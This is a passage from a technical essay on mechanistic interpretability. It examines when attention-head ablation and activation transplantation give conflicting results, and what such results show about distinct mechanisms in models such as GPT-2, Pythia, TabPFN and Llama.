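| Sampling error | The difference shrinks or changes sign on new prompts | Resample the prompts and see how well each method agrees with itself |
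| Replacement value or metric | Another reasonable choice reverses the result | Repeat with several replacement values, using the same score for both methods |
| Level against contrast | The methods agree once both measure the difference between two prompts | Ablate the component on both prompts and see how much of their difference disappears |
| Redundancy | Joint ablation does more damage than the separate ablations add up to | Ablate similar components together |
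| Compensation | Later components change their output after the ablation | Hold them at their intact values and ablate again |
| Unnatural state | The effect depends on activity that natural inputs don't produce | Vary the dose and clamp later neurons to their natural ranges |
| Broad context moved | A donor with the same format but different content works as well | Add control donors |

### The order of the checks

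Checking the measurement comes first because it takes little work and later checks depend on its result. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* describes a hook that zeroed a slice of an attention block's output after the block had mixed its heads. In GPT-2 small, the resulting effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of a correct ablation, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

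A score can also already be at its limit before an intervention. The same model answered none of the paper's addition questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, although the log-probability of the right answer could still fall.

The next check is for sampling error, because an unreliable difference needs no further explanation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effects of individual connections in GPT-2 small. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean. That alone doesn't make an average unreliable, since with 100 independent prompts the standard error would be only about 5% of the mean.

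Lists of important components are less stable, because small changes in the averages can push a component above or below the cutoff. Méloux and colleagues repeated a search for circuits on resampled data and compared the results by their Jaccard index, the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks, below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections.

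If the lists from two runs of the same method overlap by 0.56, a similar overlap between an ablation list and a transplantation list is not evidence that the methods disagree.

Replacement values and metrics are also fairly easy to vary. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) adds the reference distribution to the choices that papers often leave unstated. Trying natural replacement values at this stage makes the later checks easier to interpret, since some apparent compensation may be a reaction to an unnatural value.

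A researcher can separate level from contrast by ablating the component on both prompts and measuring how much of the difference between the two scores disappears. In an additive network, that amount equals the effect of a transplant, no matter which constant the ablation substitutes for the activation. If the methods now agree, the original disagreement came from comparing a level with a contrast. If they still disagree, something nonlinear is involved.

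Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, made this kind of measurement in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Each prompt contained 200 letters, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and the score compared two arbitrary answer words. They measured how much of the score difference between the two types of prompt disappeared when they zeroed a set of attention heads, and how much of it they could reproduce by transplanting activations from the other type.

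They prove that if nonlinear effects change each result by at most $\varepsilon$, both results lie within $\varepsilon$ of the heads' direct contribution to the difference, so the two can differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. When all the Bs came first, one head gave scores of 0.906 for removal and 0.974 for recovery, where 1 is perfect. When all the Cs came first, even 12 heads gave only 0.655 and 0.759.

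Tests for redundancy and compensation come later because they require intervening on other components, and their results are hard to interpret until the replacement value is settled. Clamping comes later still because it can remove genuine effects along with artificial ones. Control donors matter most when the claim is about what information an activation carries, so a researcher making that claim should run this check earlier.

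Even when every check passes, the researcher still needs positive evidence for two mechanisms. To get it, they need to say what each mechanism does and predict an experiment in which one changes and the other doesn't.

### Heads that write the answer and heads that oppose it

Attention heads are called function-vector heads when transplanting their outputs into a prompt with shuffled examples helps restore the task. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) found that some candidate heads support the right answer while others oppose it.

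Wang chose as candidates the heads whose direct contribution to the right answer depended on the labels in the examples, and added the heads with the largest direct contributions overall. Wang did not use the usual transplantation score, and no one has tested how much the heads it would select overlap with these.

The experiments used three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four pairs of digits, each pair labeled A or B, and the model had to label a fifth pair. In one family of tasks, the label depended on a comparison, such as whether the digits add up to more than 7. In the other, it depended on divisibility, such as whether their sum is a multiple of 3.

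Wang then took pairs of prompts with the same question but different rules, and intervened on each head's direct route to the output. Heads that moved the score at least 5% of the way towards the clean result were "writers", and heads that moved it at least 5% the other way were "cancellers". Across the six combinations of model and task, there were 54 writer and 27 canceller assignments, and some heads were counted in both tasks.

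The table shows what happened when Wang zeroed each group on 500 new prompts. The first three result columns give the change in the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

| Rules and model | Without writers | Without cancellers | Without both | Normal accuracy | Accuracy without cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
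| Comparison, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Comparison, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Divisibility, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| Divisibility, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Divisibility, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

In the first row, removing both groups together has no net effect, although each group matters by itself, so a researcher who ablated them only together would have missed the role of both.

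Ablation and direct-path intervention agree here about whether a group helps or hurts, but they agree less about which heads matter most. On the comparison rules, the 20 heads with the largest mean-ablation effects in each model included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On the divisibility rules, the top 20 included 16 of 27 writers and 1 of 13 cancellers.

The groups' opposite effects are unlikely to come from sampling error, because they kept their signs on five more selections of prompts. The replacement value doesn't explain them either, since mean ablation gave the same signs. But it does affect accuracy a great deal. In the 1-billion-parameter model on divisibility, zeroing the writers lowered accuracy from 54.6% to 31.2%, while replacing them with their means raised it to 63.4%.

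Several explanations remain possible for the writers' low ranking on the comparison rules. The writers may be redundant, or other heads may compensate when one is missing. The interventions also measured different things, because the intervention that defined the writers covered only a head's direct route to the output, while an ablation also includes the head's effects through later components.

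Wang's results support the claim that heads make two opposing contributions to these tasks, but not that they use two distinct mechanisms. Sorting heads by sign always produces a positive and a negative group, so the evidence for opposing contributions is that the groups' effects carried over to new prompts. The models were also poor at the tasks, scoring 55 to 61% accuracy with only two labels to choose from.

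Another result counts against treating cancellation as a separate mechanism. In the smallest model, the cancellers identified in the comparison task helped when the task was to give antonyms, where removing them lowered the logit of the right answer by 1.56. A single operation could produce both effects. For example, a head that promotes the opposite of whatever it attends to would help with antonyms but hurt when the attended label is correct.

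### Layer 0 and layer 6 in TabPFN

The TabPFN experiments seem to offer a simpler case. The network has 18 layers, each with three heads that move information between the columns of a table. In the main test it had to predict $y = ab + c$ from examples. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* reports the following peaks, in standard deviations:

| Head number | Largest ablation effect | Largest transplantation effect |
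|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 (layer 13) | 0.228 (layer 13) |
| 1 | 0.016 (layer 12) | 0.196 (layer 12) |
| 2 | 0.076 (layer 0) | 0.228 (layer 6) |

The paper describes head 2 as most necessary at one layer and most restorable at another. But the heads numbered 2 in layers 0 and 6 are separate components with separate weights. Their shared number is arbitrary, because swapping heads 1 and 2 within layer 6, together with their weights, would not change the function the network computes. At most, the result shows two components ranking in opposite orders on the two tests, rather than one component scoring high on one test and low on the other.

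The ablation peak at layer 0 is probably not a sampling accident, since it was 0.078 with 64 samples and 0.076 with 512, but most other alternatives to distinct mechanisms remain possible. The paper doesn't specify the ablation's replacement value, and a different value might move the peak. An equally good explanation is that the layer 0 head supplies something every prediction needs, which the transplant would miss because it detects only what changes when the researchers shift an input. Ablating the head on both the clean and the shifted inputs would test this.

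A second task, with 50 columns, doesn't settle the question. Among heads numbered 2, ablation now had its largest effect at layer 16, which the authors tentatively attribute to the task's complexity. But the effect there was 0.074, compared with 0.066 at layer 0, so the shift from layer 0 to layer 16 reflects only a small difference between two peaks. Transplants into head 2 at layer 13 moved the prediction away from the clean value by 18.5% of the gap.

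These measurements therefore don't establish that the two heads are distinct mechanisms. The heads may well do different work, but the results would look much the same if they carried out successive steps of one computation.

### Two kinds of head for learning from examples

Researchers have proposed either induction heads or function-vector heads as the main reason language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They identified function-vector heads by transplantation, and induction heads by how strongly each head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

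The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score didn't overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the rest. The two scores were still related, since a typical function-vector head was at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore kept the top function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa.

They mean-ablated between 1 and 20% of the heads and tested the models on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the function-vector heads. Under the exclusion rule, removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads.

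Earlier work measured learning from context by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and this measure gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models.

This is a standard crossed result, with two groups of components and two measures. It counts against the idea that one group is just more important, or that removing it does more general damage. Zero ablation and replacing a head's output with another head's led to similar conclusions about accuracy, and the new tasks guard against selection effects.

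Redundancy is harder to exclude because the function-vector heads left intact also have high induction scores and may have compensated for the ablated heads. The second measure is also limited because it is a difference between two losses, so an ablation that raises the loss equally at both positions leaves it unchanged.

Even so, this case comes closest to showing distinct mechanisms, at least for groups of heads in the larger models. The evidence comes from testing each of two groups of heads on both behaviours, not from a disagreement between ablation and transplantation. Those two methods agreed, since the heads with high transplantation scores were the ones whose ablation hurt accuracy.

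One mechanism may still develop from the other during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, while Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. They think induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, but also consider that some heads may implement both mechanisms.

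### Causal heads and invariant heads

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, also found a separation between heads that affect the answer and heads that represent the task the same way regardless of its format. They used seven relations, such as antonyms and cause-and-effect, and presented each as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English.

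To find the causal heads, they transplanted each head's average clean output into prompts with disrupted examples. To find the invariant heads, they checked whether a head's outputs were more alike for two prompts about the same relation than for prompts about different relations, regardless of format. The top five causal heads and the top five invariant heads did not overlap in any of four Llama and Qwen models.

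The longer lists overlap more than this suggests. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the two top-100 lists shared 28 heads, while two random lists of 100 would share about 10.

Opiełka and colleagues also summed the outputs of each group into a vector and used that vector to steer the model. In one test, the prompt mixed examples of antonyms and French translation and ended with "salty". The table shows which token gained the most probability in Llama 3.1 70B after they added an antonym vector.

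| Source of the vector | From causal heads | From invariant heads |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The multiple-choice vector from the causal heads carried over the format of its source, as the rival "broad context" explanation would predict. The invariant heads' vector carried the relation more reliably, but it had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples. The researchers also multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15, so some of the steering results may be due to an unnatural state in the network.

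They checked whether the causal heads stood out only because the donor and receiver had the same format. Across six combinations of different formats in the 70-billion-parameter model, none of the top five heads was an invariant head. But in the two combinations where the receiver was a multiple-choice prompt, the largest effect of any head was only 0.02 and 0.01, so those two provide little evidence.

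This comparison doesn't show distinct mechanisms either, because one of the two lists doesn't come from an intervention. Similar outputs show what a head represents but not how the network uses that information. The researchers didn't ablate the invariant heads, and they leave two explanations open. The invariant heads may detect the task and pass it on to the causal heads, or they may be a backup.

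These explanations make different predictions. If the invariant heads pass the task on, ablating them should change what the causal heads write. If they are a backup, ablating them should have little effect unless the causal heads are ablated too.

Different lists of heads are weak evidence for separate mechanisms. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) compared two sets of 254 heads that shared only 13, in Mamba-2 models. On one class of tokens, ablating the second set had at least as large an effect as ablating the first. The shared heads accounted for only part of the effect, since each set still mattered without them.

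### What agreement proves

Ablation and transplantation can agree and both be wrong, because they usually share the same hooks, prompts, score and network, and an error in any of these can affect both. For example, a hook that changes a mixture of heads does so whether it inserts zero or a donor's activation, so both results could point to the same wrong head.

The two methods can also agree because of arithmetic, for example when mean ablation has half the effect of swapping activations. Counteracting components can also shrink both results by the same proportion.

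Another reason for caution is that Li and colleagues chose heads that did well on removal and recovery together, which partly explains the high scores on both. Random sets of heads from the same layers scored below 0.1 on both, which shows that the chosen heads are unusual but not that they form a single mechanism.

A better test is to ablate the heads on a new task. Li and colleagues ablated eight heads that they had selected using only letter strings with yes-or-no answers, and measured the effect on a task with ordinary sentences. The model read 16 reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and had to say whether more of them supported one state than the other. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads from the same layers. An error specific to the letter strings would not explain this, although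 a general disruption of yes-or-no answers might.

### How many mechanisms are there?

A deeper objection to the whole inquiry is that the number of mechanisms depends on the level of description. The IOI circuit is one mechanism if described as "output the name that occurs once", seven if each group of heads counts separately, and many more at the level of neurons. If the count depends on the researcher's choice, no experiment could show that there are really two mechanisms.

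Causal abstraction, the framework that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues developed, offers a reply. A researcher first proposes a simple model whose variables correspond to parts of the network. The simple model is a correct description if intervening on the network has the same result as making the matching intervention on the model:

$$\tau(\text{network after } i) = \text{simple model after } \omega(i).$$

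Here $i$ is an intervention on the network, $\omega$ translates it into an intervention on the simple model, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into values of the model's variables. The researcher can choose any level, but the equation may be false at that level.

Suppose one description has a single variable for everything the network represents about the names in an IOI prompt, while a finer one has separate variables for which name is repeated and where it first occurred. The finer description's claim that there are two signals is testable, because it predicts that changing the position while keeping the name fixed will have its own effect. Wang and colleagues confirmed that prediction with transplants. The coarser description isn't false, since its single variable can consist of the two finer ones.

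The reply is limited because several simple models may pass the same tests. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available evidence can't tell apart. They compare the problem to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised, so it takes a magnet to distinguish them. For the two IOI signals, transplants revealed a distinction that ablation would not have shown.

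Having more parts to choose from doesn't remove this ambiguity. When Méloux and colleagues varied the settings of a circuit search in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one setting produced a circuit of 10 connections for the Greater-Than task and another produced one of 28. The two circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet each circuit's answer differed from the full model's on about 20% of prompts. The circuits clearly differ in their connections, but their error rates are not evidence that they compute the answer in different ways.
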